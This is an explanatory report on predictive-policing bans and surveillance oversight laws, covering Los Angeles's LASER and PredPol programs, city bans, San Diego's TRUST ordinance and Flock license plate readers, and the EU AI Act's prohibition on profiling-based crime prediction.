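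| Pittsburgh | September 2020, council 8–0 | Yes, the council can, or the public safety director for 90 days | Lawsuits for damages, in the draft | Unclear, but may need approval |
| New Orleans | December 2020, council 6–1 | No | Unclear when it passed | Probably legal |
| Oakland | January 2021, council 8–0 | No | Lawsuits for a court order or damages, and discipline of staff | Legal |
| Bellingham | November 2021, 57 percent of voters | No | Predictions barred as evidence | Unclear, but police publish a similar map |

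None of the five laws clearly forbids maps of past crimes. All five would have covered PredPol, one of the two Los Angeles programs. But an analyst drew the LASER Zones around clusters on a shaded map, so they would probably have been legal in Oakland and New Orleans. The Neighborhood Engagement Areas that Los Angeles has used since 2020 would probably be legal there too. It is less clear whether the laws would have covered LASER's list of Chronic Offenders, because an analyst added up the scores and a lawyer for the police could argue that this was not a "computer algorithm". The exception for maps makes the laws practical, because police can hardly work without knowing where crimes have happened, but it also lets them keep returning to the same neighborhoods based on their own records.

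### Whether Los Angeles influenced the bans

The clearest sign that the cities influenced one another is the wording of their laws. Bellingham's definition of predictive policing is almost word for word the one Santa Cruz passed a year earlier. Pittsburgh's draft has the same list in the same order (the profile of likely offenders, their identity, the location and frequency of crime, and the people affected) and a similar test for approval. New Orleans also used the phrase "information or trends". Either the later cities copied Santa Cruz or they all worked from a shared model, perhaps from a national group such as the ACLU. Oakland's wording came from its own negotiations with the police.

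There is much less evidence that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition influenced any of these bans. The account of how Santa Cruz's ban began traces it to the ACLU panel. The reasons people gave in Pittsburgh and New Orleans were mostly local, such as the protest arrests and the hidden facial recognition searches. Organizers in Bellingham could draw on the city's own disputes of 2014 and 2015. The coalition may still have had some influence, since activists in different cities read each other's reports, but no document or participant confirms it.

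Oakland is the exception. The letter from the 17 groups gives LASER as its first example of software that does not work. It quotes a magazine's summary that the LAPD had looked into the program and found "almost no conclusion could be made" about its effectiveness. The Inspector General's audit, which the coalition had demanded, had reached essentially that conclusion. The coalition did not sign the letter, but its campaign helped Oakland indirectly by bringing about an audit that others could cite. The letter also cites the police chief of neighboring Richmond, California, who had dropped PredPol because it wasn't worth the price.

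The groups behind the bans asked in their letter for a ban on a kind of software and accepted that police would keep their heat maps, but the coalition opposed the maps as well.

### Crime and policing after the bans

No study has measured what happened to crime, stops or arrests in any of the five cities after its ban. Such a study would be difficult because none of the bans is known to have ended a program that police were using every day. Santa Cruz had stopped using PredPol three years before its ban, New Orleans had stopped using Palantir's program two years before its own, and Pittsburgh's police said they had no such software. If patrols did not change when a law took effect, a later change in crime can't be attributed to the law.

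Either side of the debate over Bellingham's ban could easily misuse the city's crime figures. Property crimes rose 24 percent, from 5,381 in 2021, the year of the vote, to 6,694 in 2022. By 2024 they had fallen to 4,079, or 24 percent below the 2021 figure, and violent crimes had fallen from 405 to 341.

Los Angeles would be a better test because its police used PredPol until April 2020. But the pandemic changed crime and policing that spring, so even there the effect of dropping the software would be hard to isolate.

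### Chicago dropped its list without a ban

Chicago ended a much larger program without passing a law. Its Strategic Subject List began as a pilot in 2013 with 426 people whom the police considered most at risk of gun violence. The RAND Corporation's 2016 evaluation found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police seemed to be using the list to find suspects, though it was meant partly to protect people. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people, most of whom had come to police attention through an arrest.

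The Chicago police shut the program down on November 1, 2019, while the city's Inspector General was investigating it. In an advisory published in January 2020, the Inspector General criticized the scores as unreliable, the training of officers as poor, and the controls on access to the data as weak. The Inspector General also warned that the program could penalize people for arrests that had never led to a conviction, a problem the Los Angeles audit had found in LASER the year before.

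Chicago's decision probably changed street policing more than any of the five bans did when it passed, because it ended a list that officers could consult. But city law does not stop the department from building another. In Santa Cruz, a police chief who wanted PredPol's successor would have to persuade the council in public that it will not perpetuate bias.

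## Oversight laws as the alternative to a ban

A ban forbids a particular kind of software, while an oversight law covers most of the surveillance technology a city uses. Under an oversight law, police can keep or buy a tool if they disclose it and write rules for it, and in the stronger versions the city council must also approve it. Campaigners call these community control ordinances, after a national campaign by the ACLU. Seattle passed one of the first and strongest in 2017, according to Katell, Dailey and colleagues' *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019), which also lists Berkeley, Cambridge and Nashville.

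The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition opposes oversight laws. San Diego is a good place to test its reasons, because the city council approved police cameras under an oversight law in 2023 and removed them under the same law in November 2026.

### How San Diego's ordinance works

San Diego passed its Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in 2022 and amended it in 2024. Suppose the police there want software that ranks bus stops each morning by their risk of robbery. The amended text, San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), counts software designed to forecast crime as surveillance technology, so the request would go through most of these steps:

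1. Inventory. City staff list the surveillance technology the city already has. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, ranks the items by how much they could affect civil rights, and staff submit them for review in roughly that order. The bus stop software would be new, so it would skip this step.
2. Use policy. The police write rules on who may see the rankings, what officers may do with them, how long the department keeps the data, and what happens to anyone who breaks the rules.
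3. Public meetings. The police discuss the policy at a meeting for every council district where they would use the software, and collect comments.
4. Impact report. The police describe the software and its algorithm, its cost, the harm it might do to marginalized groups, the alternatives they considered, and the experience of other cities.
5. Board review. The Privacy Advisory Board has 90 days to support the proposal, ask for changes, object or take no position. Its advice does not bind the council.
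6. Council vote. The council may approve the software only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights will be safe, and that no effective alternative would cost less money and do less harm to those rights.
7. Annual review. The police report each year on how they used the software, what it cost and what residents complained about. The council can then keep the policy, change it or rescind it.

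Read literally, the third finding in the council's test is hard to make, because the council should refuse the software if an ordinary map of past robberies would guide patrols just as well. But council members make the findings themselves, largely from documents the police wrote. According to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026), the different districts typically share a single meeting, which the police broadcast to other locations where an officer takes questions.

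The annual review also favors keeping a tool, because police need a majority vote to start using new software, but an approved policy stays in force until a majority changes or rescinds it. If police break the rules, a person they used the technology on can sue for at least $1,000 after giving the city 30 days to fix the problem. A court can order the city to pay up to $15,000 of that person's lawyers' fees.

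### New York's weaker law

New York City passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in June 2020. Under the act, the police write the use policies and assess the impact of their own tools, and the City Council does not vote on them. If the police wanted the bus stop software, residents could read the policy and object to it, but the council would have to pass a separate law to stop the purchase.

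The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition called the act the easiest win available that summer, when people in mass protests were demanding much more. The coalition points out that a few months later, the act's supporters were calling it "weak" and complaining that the police had tried to evade it.

Berkeley's law gives elected officials much more power. Under the Berkeley Municipal Code, the city manager needs the council's approval of a use policy before acquiring a tool, though the civilian police review commission cannot block a tool by opposing it. The same chapter bans facial recognition, so a city can have both an oversight law and a ban.

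### The coalition's case against these laws

The coalition sees both kinds of law as "surveillance bureaucracy", and it makes four main objections.

Official approval can make surveillance look legitimate. Once a city has held hearings and adopted a policy, police can answer critics by pointing to the procedure. The coalition's example is an endorsement rather than a law, from the Vera Institute of Justice, a national reform organization that promoted Operation LASER as a model for other cities. The LAPD cited this when residents objected to the program. Supporters of oversight laws could reply that police also use technology where no such law exists, and that residents can't oppose a tool they have never heard of.

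Police also control the information, since they write the policies and decide what to disclose. Disclosure can be incomplete even when everyone acts in good faith. In earlier research on Seattle's ordinance, some members of Katell's team found that city staff did not consider any of their surveillance tools algorithmic, although several used machine learning to recognize text or faces. Staff who don't know that a system contains an algorithm can hardly report the algorithm's errors.

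The third objection is that surveillance proposals are almost never rejected under oversight laws. The coalition cites Brian Hofer, who chaired the Oakland commission that wrote the city's ban and who runs the nonprofit Secure Justice. Emails the coalition obtained show that he told the LAPD in a private presentation that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under the kind of law he was proposing. The coalition infers that police officials welcomed this.

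The coalition's last objection is that the process absorbs campaigners' effort. People who might have built a movement against police surveillance sit on advisory boards and comment on drafts instead, and they come to depend on the institutions they set out to oppose. Police budgets can grow as well. Two months after Hofer gave a public presentation at the LAPD's invitation, the department included his proposals in a request for $213 million more.

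The coalition goes further and calls reform advocacy "a form of counterinsurgency", comparing reformers to the agents who once infiltrated radical groups. This is the weakest part of its argument, because the essay shows reformers advising the police in private, sometimes against the coalition's interests, but does not show them spying on activists or deceiving activists about what the reformers wanted.

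### The reformers it criticizes

The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, helps police departments write rules for their technology. It says it wants to "strengthen policing" and to "reimagine public safety". The LAPD hired it in 2017 to run a public consultation on body cameras. Its funders include Axon, which makes the cameras, and ShotSpotter, whose chief executive sits on the project's board. The coalition writes that the LAPD paid Axon $36 million after adopting the project's policies. It also writes that the project's founder, Barry Friedman, met the LAPD in 2020 about helping police "overcome the negative perceptions of tech".

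This is a serious conflict of interest, much like the stock that PredPol's founders held while they tested their own algorithm. It gives a city good reason to have someone else check the project's work, but the coalition doesn't identify any rule that the project weakened to suit a funder. The meeting with the LAPD is more damaging, because a group that advises on whether the public should accept a technology shouldn't also offer to make it more popular.

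The coalition describes Hofer as an outsider with no ties to Los Angeles and no accountability to its residents. The ban he helped write in Oakland shows that he was willing to refuse technology. But events in Oakland also support the coalition's case, because the city council expanded its police cameras in 2025 against the privacy commission's advice.

The coalition also quotes emails by the law professor Andrew Ferguson that are hard to reconcile with his public advice to consult residents before choosing a technology. A month after LASER ended, Ferguson wrote to an LAPD deputy chief about "predictive policing 2.0" and suggested a "pivot to a more police accountability focus". He proposed the same idea to the manager of a PredPol competitor, adding that the new product could work the same way and would be "just pitched differently".

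The idea has some merit because software that tracks patrol cars could show supervisors which streets officers visit too often. But residents would see the same patrols if only the sales pitch changed. PredPol's slogan changed in a similar way when the company became Geolitica, from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". The emails went to the LAPD and a different company, so they do not show that PredPol got the idea from Ferguson.

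### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, mainly to measure traffic and find free parking spaces. The police took more than a year to realize that the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), an immigrant and refugee group in the campaign.

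Residents protested when they learned that police were using the cameras, and by late summer 2020 the city had shut off all of the roughly 3,000 cameras. No oversight law existed yet, but more than 30 organizations had formed the TRUST SD Coalition, whose members wrote the ordinance over three years. The council gave it final approval unanimously on August 2, 2022, according to *San Diego’s Surveillance Technology Now Under City Council Oversight* (2022), an article on the local blog OB Rag.

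The police soon asked for cameras again, this time on 500 streetlights and with license plate readers. They held nine community meetings and answered more than 100 questions and requests from the Privacy Advisory Board. In June 2023 all six board members present voted to recommend rejecting the proposal. In the text they adopted, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, they objected that the police had left out critical information that the ordinance required.

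The council approved the cameras 7–2 and the plate readers 6–3 on August 1. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reported that members of the majority argued that the city had followed its surveillance policy and that the policy was working as intended. Sean Elo-Rivera, the council president, voted no and called overriding the board "a bad look", according to Government Technology. The ordinance gave supporters a reason to vote for cameras that the city had shut off three years before, an outcome the coalition in Los Angeles had warned of.

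### Exemptions and overruled advice

The city struggled to carry out the rest of the law. By July 2023 it had more than 300 existing tools to review, and none had completed the process, according to *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* (Wray, 2023). The council extended the deadline to September 2026. A review this slow can leave the oldest tools in use without approval, though reviewing 300 tools would be a lot of work for any volunteer board.

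Mayor Todd Gloria then proposed amendments, which the council passed in February 2024. Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and member of the TRUST SD Coalition, had described the draft to KPBS (2023) as "an entirely rewritten ordinance". The amended law exempts security cameras on city property, many police databases, and city staff while they work on federal task forces. It also exempts software that the police use to analyze technology that the council has already approved or that is itself exempt.

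The police relied on that last exemption in December 2025, when they signed a contract for Flock Nova, a platform that combines data from sources such as license plate readers and 911 calls. They didn't tell the board, the council or the public. The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not dispute the decision but asked for a say in similar cases, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). Councilmember Henry Foster III called the use of the exemption intentional. The police said they were not using the platform.

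Police records systems are exempt, so a department could also argue that forecasting software that analyzes only crime reports is exempt. The argument might fail because the ordinance explicitly covers forecasting software. But city departments are the first to decide whether a tool needs review, and in the Nova case nobody outside the city government knew there was anything to dispute.

In November 2025 the board advised the council to stop using the plate readers until the police fixed several problems. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) stated that neither Flock nor the police complied with the ordinance. The city had no practical way to check who had seen data on Flock's servers, so the board wanted a written assurance from the company. Nobody at the city seemed to be reading Flock's security audits, and the one Flock supplied did not cover privacy.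 The board also criticized the police department's evidence of success. For instance, the police reported that the readers had helped with 11 homicide cases but did not give the total number of homicides.

A week later a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. On December 9 the full council heard from hundreds of people, most of whom opposed the readers, and renewed the cameras 6–2 and the readers 5–3. ABC 10News' *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies* reported the police department's figures of more than 600 investigations and more than 420 arrests since 2024. Gloria acknowledged that a configuration error had let other California police agencies search the city's data for a time, and Chief Scott Wahl said the department's own audit had caught it. In June 2026 a majority of the council voted again to continue the Flock contract.

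### How the council came to vote 7–0

By autumn, opposition to plate readers had grown across the country, largely because people feared federal immigration agents would use them. The ACLU's local foundation sued San Diego over its readers in September. In October Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, withdrew his support, saying families were afraid of being separated. On October 21 all four members of the budget committee voted to end the program, as described in PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026). They included Kent Lee, who had supported the readers the year before.

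Those four and Whitburn made up five votes, a majority of the nine-member council. But Gloria wanted to keep the readers, and overriding a veto takes six votes. Wahl argued that the readers had helped in more than 900 cases, and Gloria argued that the city had "the strongest privacy protections and public oversight".

On November 12 news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers during an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. Councilmember Raul Campillo, who had supported the program, called for the city to suspend it, giving suspension a sixth vote. The next day Gloria promised not to use his veto and said that "safeguards alone are not enough". The council president, Joe LaCava, had moved the annual review up from December, and on November 16 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of the readers. PANA's *San Diego City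 Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) reposts KPBS's account of these events.

By noon the day after the vote, almost all officers had lost access to the system. The police kept footage they had already saved as evidence, and the city asked Flock to erase the rest. The vote also ended the streetlight cameras, according to the headline of Hindmon and Rusch (2026), *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to shut off a fixed network of plate readers. Three weeks earlier, the Los Angeles council had fallen one vote short of blocking a pilot with 30 readers.

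### Whether the ordinance or the organizing did it

Organizing shut down cameras in San Diego in 2020 without the ordinance. The ordinance also did not produce a refusal by itself. The council voted under it in 2023 and 2025 and approved the readers both times, despite the board's objections. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the text of the law stayed the same, but immigration enforcement, the lawsuit, pressure on council members and news about the police department's conduct changed the politics.

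The ordinance did make it easier for the council to act. It required a yearly vote on whether to keep each tool, so opponents had a date to organize around, and LaCava only had to move the vote up by a few weeks. The board's reviews also put specific failings on the public record. Without the ordinance, the council could still have canceled the contract or cut its funding, but members would have had to raise the issue themselves.

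The news about internal tracking also exposed a gap in the law. The ordinance exempts technology that the city uses to investigate its own employees. The police could argue that the exemption covered their search for the officer, but it would be much harder to argue that it covered the civilian.

San Diego's experience therefore supports much of the Los Angeles coalition's argument. The police wrote the documents, the council overruled its advisers, and supporters used the procedure as a defense for three years. But the claim that such laws absorb campaigners does not fit San Diego. The TRUST SD Coalition wrote the ordinance, fought the changes that weakened it, and was still organizing in 2026, when it helped to end the program. Its members used the annual review to demand the removal of the cameras, which is close to what the Los Angeles coalition means by refusal. Unlike the Los Angeles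 coalition, however, they had helped to build the process, which the council could also use to approve a replacement.

### How often councils say no

In December 2025, the council approved all 54 of the police department's use policies, 52 of them unanimously, for equipment that included vehicle trackers and robots for the SWAT team. Eleven months later it ended two of the 54. If Hofer's statement was accurate when he made it, votes elsewhere favored approval at least as heavily.

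A low rejection rate could mean that councils approve whatever police ask for. It could also mean that police avoid proposing tools they expect councils to reject, or change a proposal before the vote. In Oakland, police dropped optional features from a search engine after the privacy commission questioned them. San Diego kept license plate data for 30 days, compared with a year in several neighboring jurisdictions and two years in Escondido. The city's ordinance may have helped keep the period short, but two other cities in the county had the same limit.

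San Diego's council approved all 54 proposals, including one for a tool that the city's own advisers had judged out of compliance, which suggests that it did little screening in an ordinary year. However, the count leaves out anything police never proposed, and comparing cities with and without these laws would be a better test of their effect.

### A toolkit for asking better questions

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is meant to reduce the police department's advantage in information. Researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, designed it in 2018 and 2019 with a civil rights organization and two community groups. They first planned it for government employees, but the civil rights organization persuaded them to write for organizers and activists. The community groups then led them to focus on the public comment period, when residents respond to an impact report under an oversight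 law.

One of the toolkit's three parts is a flowchart that helps people work out whether a system only collects data or also analyzes it. A license plate reader, for instance, looks like a camera but also analyzes its pictures. Some readers do not detect which state issued a plate, so the system could mistake a driver from Arizona for one from Pennsylvania with a similar plate number. The flowchart treats even a spreadsheet as a possible decision system, which would help residents identify a program like LASER, which relied on analysts to add up the points.

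The second part is a list of questions about technical failures, in which a system does not work properly, and social failures, in which it works as designed and still discriminates. For PredPol, the technical question would be how many marked boxes had no crime in them. The social questions would be who lives in the boxes and what happens to them when patrols arrive. A company can address technical failures with a better algorithm, but not social ones.

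The third part is an online demonstration of facial recognition that compares ten celebrity photographs with a database of 60. The sample is far too small to measure bias. The researchers also worried that people would conclude more accurate software would solve the problem, so they added quotations from community members who objected even to accurate facial recognition.

The data scientists who advised the team preferred full technical descriptions, but these overwhelmed the organizers, so the researchers shortened the text and removed much of the machine learning vocabulary. The researchers also warned that checklists can be used for other purposes, just as wealthy neighborhoods have used environmental reviews to block affordable housing.

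Katell and colleagues describe how they designed the toolkit but do not test whether it changed any decision. An abolitionist could use it, because it prompts people to ask whether a system belongs in a democracy at all. But better questions have limited effect while a council is free to ignore the answers. San Diego's board had members with legal and cybersecurity expertise and raised detailed objections in 2023 and 2025, but the council overruled it both times.

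## The European Union's prohibition on predicting crime from profiles

The European Union's ban on crime prediction covers 27 countries but forbids less than the city bans in Oakland or Bellingham. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since February 2, 2025. It prohibits companies from selling, and police from using, some software for person-based prediction, but place-based prediction remains legal.

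### What Article 5(1)(d) forbids

Article 5 of the Act lists the uses of AI that the EU considers unacceptable. Point (d) covers AI systems that predict someone's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on that person's personality traits and characteristics. A natural person is a human being, not a company. Profiling is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behavior, reliability, finances or movements.

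The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list three conditions that must all hold for the prohibition to apply: someone sells, introduces or uses an AI system; the system assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime; and the assessment rests solely on profiling, personal traits, or both.

*Recital 42*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the prohibition on the presumption of innocence. It states that people should always be judged on "their actual behaviour". Its examples of personal characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

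The Commission gives examples of systems that are probably illegal. One predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another rates children's risk of future violence or theft partly from the risk ratings of their parents, siblings and friends, and police then register and monitor the children.

The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For example, if police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying guns in an online chat group, officers may use software that combines crime maps with license plate records of the suspects' cars, because the suspicion did not come from the software.

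### The word "solely"

A system that combines profiling with something else may be legal. To stop companies from adding a token factor, the Commission requires that the other elements be "real, substantial and meaningful". Software that scores people by age, address and debts would be illegal even if it also used their shoe size. It would probably be legal if it also used evidence that someone bought an illegal gun last month.

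Criminal records, which many real systems use, are harder to classify. The Commission accepts a tool that helps officials decide on a prisoner's early release by considering past offenses and behavior in prison. It also accepts one that helps a judge decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, even if the tool considers age group, income and employment. In both cases the person has already been charged or convicted. The guidelines contain no example of police using old arrests to rank people who are not in custody, as LASER did.

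A person-scoring system that falls outside the ban in this way is "high-risk" under the Act. The police may use it, but must meet requirements that include oversight by trained staff with the authority to stop it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that any system that misses even one condition for the ban will be high-risk. This is too broad, because the high-risk category the Commission cites covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending, so it would not include software that only ranks places.

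### What the ban leaves out

The Commission considers place-based prediction generally outside the ban because it does not assess a specific individual. One of its examples is software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime, based on past crime rates, to help police decide where to patrol. Another is a network of sensors that detects gunshots.

The Commission considers a system person-based if it uses the risk score of a place to profile a person. A program that only marked high-crime areas would not be illegal, but one that rated a man as dangerous because he lived in such an area could be.

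The ban also does not cover predictions about companies or about administrative offenses, such as petty traffic violations. A shop or bank can generally profile customers to protect its own business. Systems used only for national security are exempt from the entire Act, but a system sold for both national security and ordinary policing must comply.

### LASER and PredPol as test cases

Neither Los Angeles program was ever subject to EU law, but they make useful tests of it.

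LASER might not meet the first condition, that the system be an AI system. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce outputs such as predictions. In LASER, an analyst added up the points, so the ban would probably not have covered the list of Chronic Offenders.

If the department had instead bought software that learned from old records how to score people, one man would have the best case that his score was illegal. He is on probation, police list him as a gang member, and he has six police contacts but no points for guns or violence. His score would rest on the gang label, his probation and his record of being stopped. The police could answer that probation follows from a conviction, which is a verifiable fact. But a conviction for fraud, for instance, would be weak evidence that he was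 about to shoot someone.

The police would have a better defense for scoring a man with three violent-crime arrests and a gun incident in the past two years. Arrests are verifiable, though they do not prove guilt. His lawyer could argue that the exception concerns involvement in an actual crime, while LASER tried to identify who would offend next. No court has settled this, but the system would more likely be classified as high-risk than banned.

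A commanding officer's signature would not be enough to make the list legal. The exception requires a human assessment based on facts about a crime to come first, but here the software would produce the names before the officer reviewed them. However, the ban would not help the 112 people in the LASER database with no recorded points if officers, rather than software, had put their names forward.

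PredPol would probably count as an AI system, because it estimated its settings from crime data, but it assessed only places. It matches the Commission's example of legal patrol software almost exactly. The same reasoning would allow LASER Zones. Police would come closer to breaking the law if they bought software that raised a resident's personal score whenever PredPol marked the resident's block.

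### How the ban entered the law

The European Commission drafts EU laws, but the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the final text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, notes that the first list of banned practices did not include predictive policing.

Fair Trials, which campaigns for fairness in criminal justice, called for a ban that year, drawing on its research into predictive systems across Europe. On March 1, 2022, it published a joint statement with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. More than 40 organizations supported the statement, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to ban predictive AI systems* (2022). Fair Trials' *AI Act* later gave the number as 49, not counting Fair Trials and EDRi. The signatories included the Council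 of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Call for ban on use of AI systems in law enforcement* (2022).

The campaign mainly argued that biased police data would lead to more policing of the same communities and areas, and that predictions would violate the right to a fair trial and the presumption of innocence (Pingen, *45 civil society organisations call for prohibition of predictive and profiling AI*, 2022). In May 2022 the campaigners proposed their own wording for the law. EDRi's *Prohibit predictive and profiling AI systems in law enforcement and criminal justice* (2022) argued that "no number of safeguards, short of a full statutory prohibition" would protect people.

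The campaigners wanted to ban predictions about places as well as people. Amnesty International's *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023) records that fourteen organizations drafted a statement to Parliament in April 2023 that listed "location / place-based and person-based" systems.

Parliament gave them much of what they wanted. In May two committees approved a ban that left out the word "solely" and covered predictions about people or groups based on profiling or on personal characteristics, "including the person's location, or past criminal behaviour". Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing* includes the full text. Both members leading the bill through Parliament supported a ban, and one, Dragoș Tudorache, said that predictive policing "goes against the presumption of innocence". On June 14 the full Parliament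 adopted its position on the whole Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023).

Parliament's text would have stopped police from making a profile legal by adding an arrest record. It is less clear whether the text covered PredPol. Fair Trials presented it as a ban on predictive policing in general, and critics of PredPol could have argued that a neighborhood's recorded crimes are the past behavior of a group. The company could have replied that a forecast based on the type, place and time of crimes does not profile anyone.

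In July, campaigners were still asking for a ban on systems that target "locations or areas", according to Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023). EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) reported that the final negotiations stalled over exceptions for police and national security. The deal reached on December 8 did not ban location-based systems. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* called the result "a small victory" and blamed national governments for weakening the prohibitions. Daniel Leufer, a digital rights campaigner, wrote that a leaked draft was so vague that it "wouldn't ban any existing system", as quoted in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*.

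| Practice | Parliament's 2023 text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst adds up LASER points | Unclear | Probably legal |
| Software scores people by gang label and police contacts | Illegal | Probably illegal |
| Software scores people by violent-crime arrests | Illegal | Probably legal, but high-risk |
| Analysts draw LASER Zones around gun crime | Probably legal | Legal |
| PredPol marks boxes for patrol | Unclear | Legal |
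| Software raises people's scores for living in a PredPol box | Illegal | Illegal if the score rests only on their profile |

The campaign very likely helped put the ban into the Act. The first draft had no such ban, the campaigners spent two years asking for one, and members of Parliament gave the same reasons when they voted for it. Sharma also credits advocacy for the bans added after 2021 and says political compromise narrowed them.

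### Professional advocates and a neighborhood campaign

The European campaign and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition both rejected safeguards as a substitute for a ban, but they worked differently. The Europeans were mostly lawyers and policy staff at established organizations, who drafted legal text and lobbied lawmakers. They also supported weaker measures in the same bill, such as a public register of high-risk systems and a right to an explanation. The Los Angeles coalition would probably have called these measures "surveillance bureaucracy". It relied on residents, records requests and pressure at public meetings.

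European campaigners won a legal ban that no police chief can reverse, but it is not known to have ended any program. The Los Angeles coalition helped end two programs that police were using.

The choice of argument may also help explain why the prohibition covers profiles of people but not crime maps. The presumption of innocence is a strong reason not to score a person, but it does not apply to places, so governments could accept it without giving up the maps. The Los Angeles coalition argued about patrols, displacement and who controls a neighborhood, and these arguments applied to PredPol as much as to LASER. The European campaigners made similar points about over-policed areas, but these did not prevail.

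Enforcing the European ban still depends on someone finding the systems it covers. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that the process begins when the public or its advocates discover a system and start to criticize it. Fair Trials reported that the AI Act exempts police from listing details of their high-risk systems in the public register, which will make the systems harder to discover.

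### Fines and enforcement

Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so in some places the seller of an illegal system might face a fine while the police force that used it would not.

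National authorities enforce most of the Act, an arrangement that an earlier post in the same Future of Privacy Forum series calls "highly fragmented and decentralized". *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Judges could therefore read "solely" more strictly or more loosely than the Commission does. As of late 2026, there appear to be no reports of a fine or court ruling under Article 5(1)(d).

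Dutch authorities have acted against one person-based tool, but for reasons other than the EU prohibition. The Netherlands' probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. After an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law, the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec when describing the opportunities such systems offer law enforcement.

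In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It added two bans to Article 5, on AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, but did not widen the ban on crime prediction. It also set December 2, 2027, as the start date for the main requirements on high-risk police systems. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2, 2030, to comply. A police force could therefore keep scoring people by their arrest records for years before the Act's safeguards applied, as long as it did not significantly change the system's design.

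### Germany's limits on police data analysis

On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across their stored data. Hesse's police were already doing this with a platform built on Palantir's software. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organization, had coordinated the legal challenges.

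The court allowed such analysis within limits. It held that combining separate files can reveal new and intimate information about people, including those police have no reason to suspect, and so interferes with their right to control their personal data. When the analysis is highly intrusive, police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, from a sufficiently specific danger. Lawmakers can allow it in less serious situations if they strictly limit the data and the methods. Neither law met these requirements, so the court struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, restricting its use in the meantime.

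The German ruling would have restricted LASER more than the AI Act would. LASER's analysts often searched people's records in Palantir without evidence of a specific danger. The court's test would apply whether a person or a machine then added up the points. But it would do little to restrict PredPol, whose forecasts used no personal data.

The ruling has not stopped the spread of these tools. Pfeffer (2026) reports in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the federal government and the states are writing new rules for automated police analysis, which usually counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Many of the constitutional limits remain unsettled.

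### Crime prediction in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, which reported that almost three quarters of the country's police forces had used predictive systems and called for a ban on both place-based and person-based prediction. It objected to place-based systems because of the feedback loop that critics of PredPol had described.

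The UK government, by contrast, announced plans in August 2025 for an AI-assisted map of England and Wales that would predict where crimes such as knife attacks were likely to happen. It aimed to have the map in operation by 2030. The Ministry of Justice had also been studying whether data on people with criminal convictions could help predict who would commit murder, a project it described as research. The map would be legal under the EU's rules because it predicts where crimes will happen. A tool built from the murder research would probably be high-risk rather than banned if it relied on convictions as well as personal characteristics.

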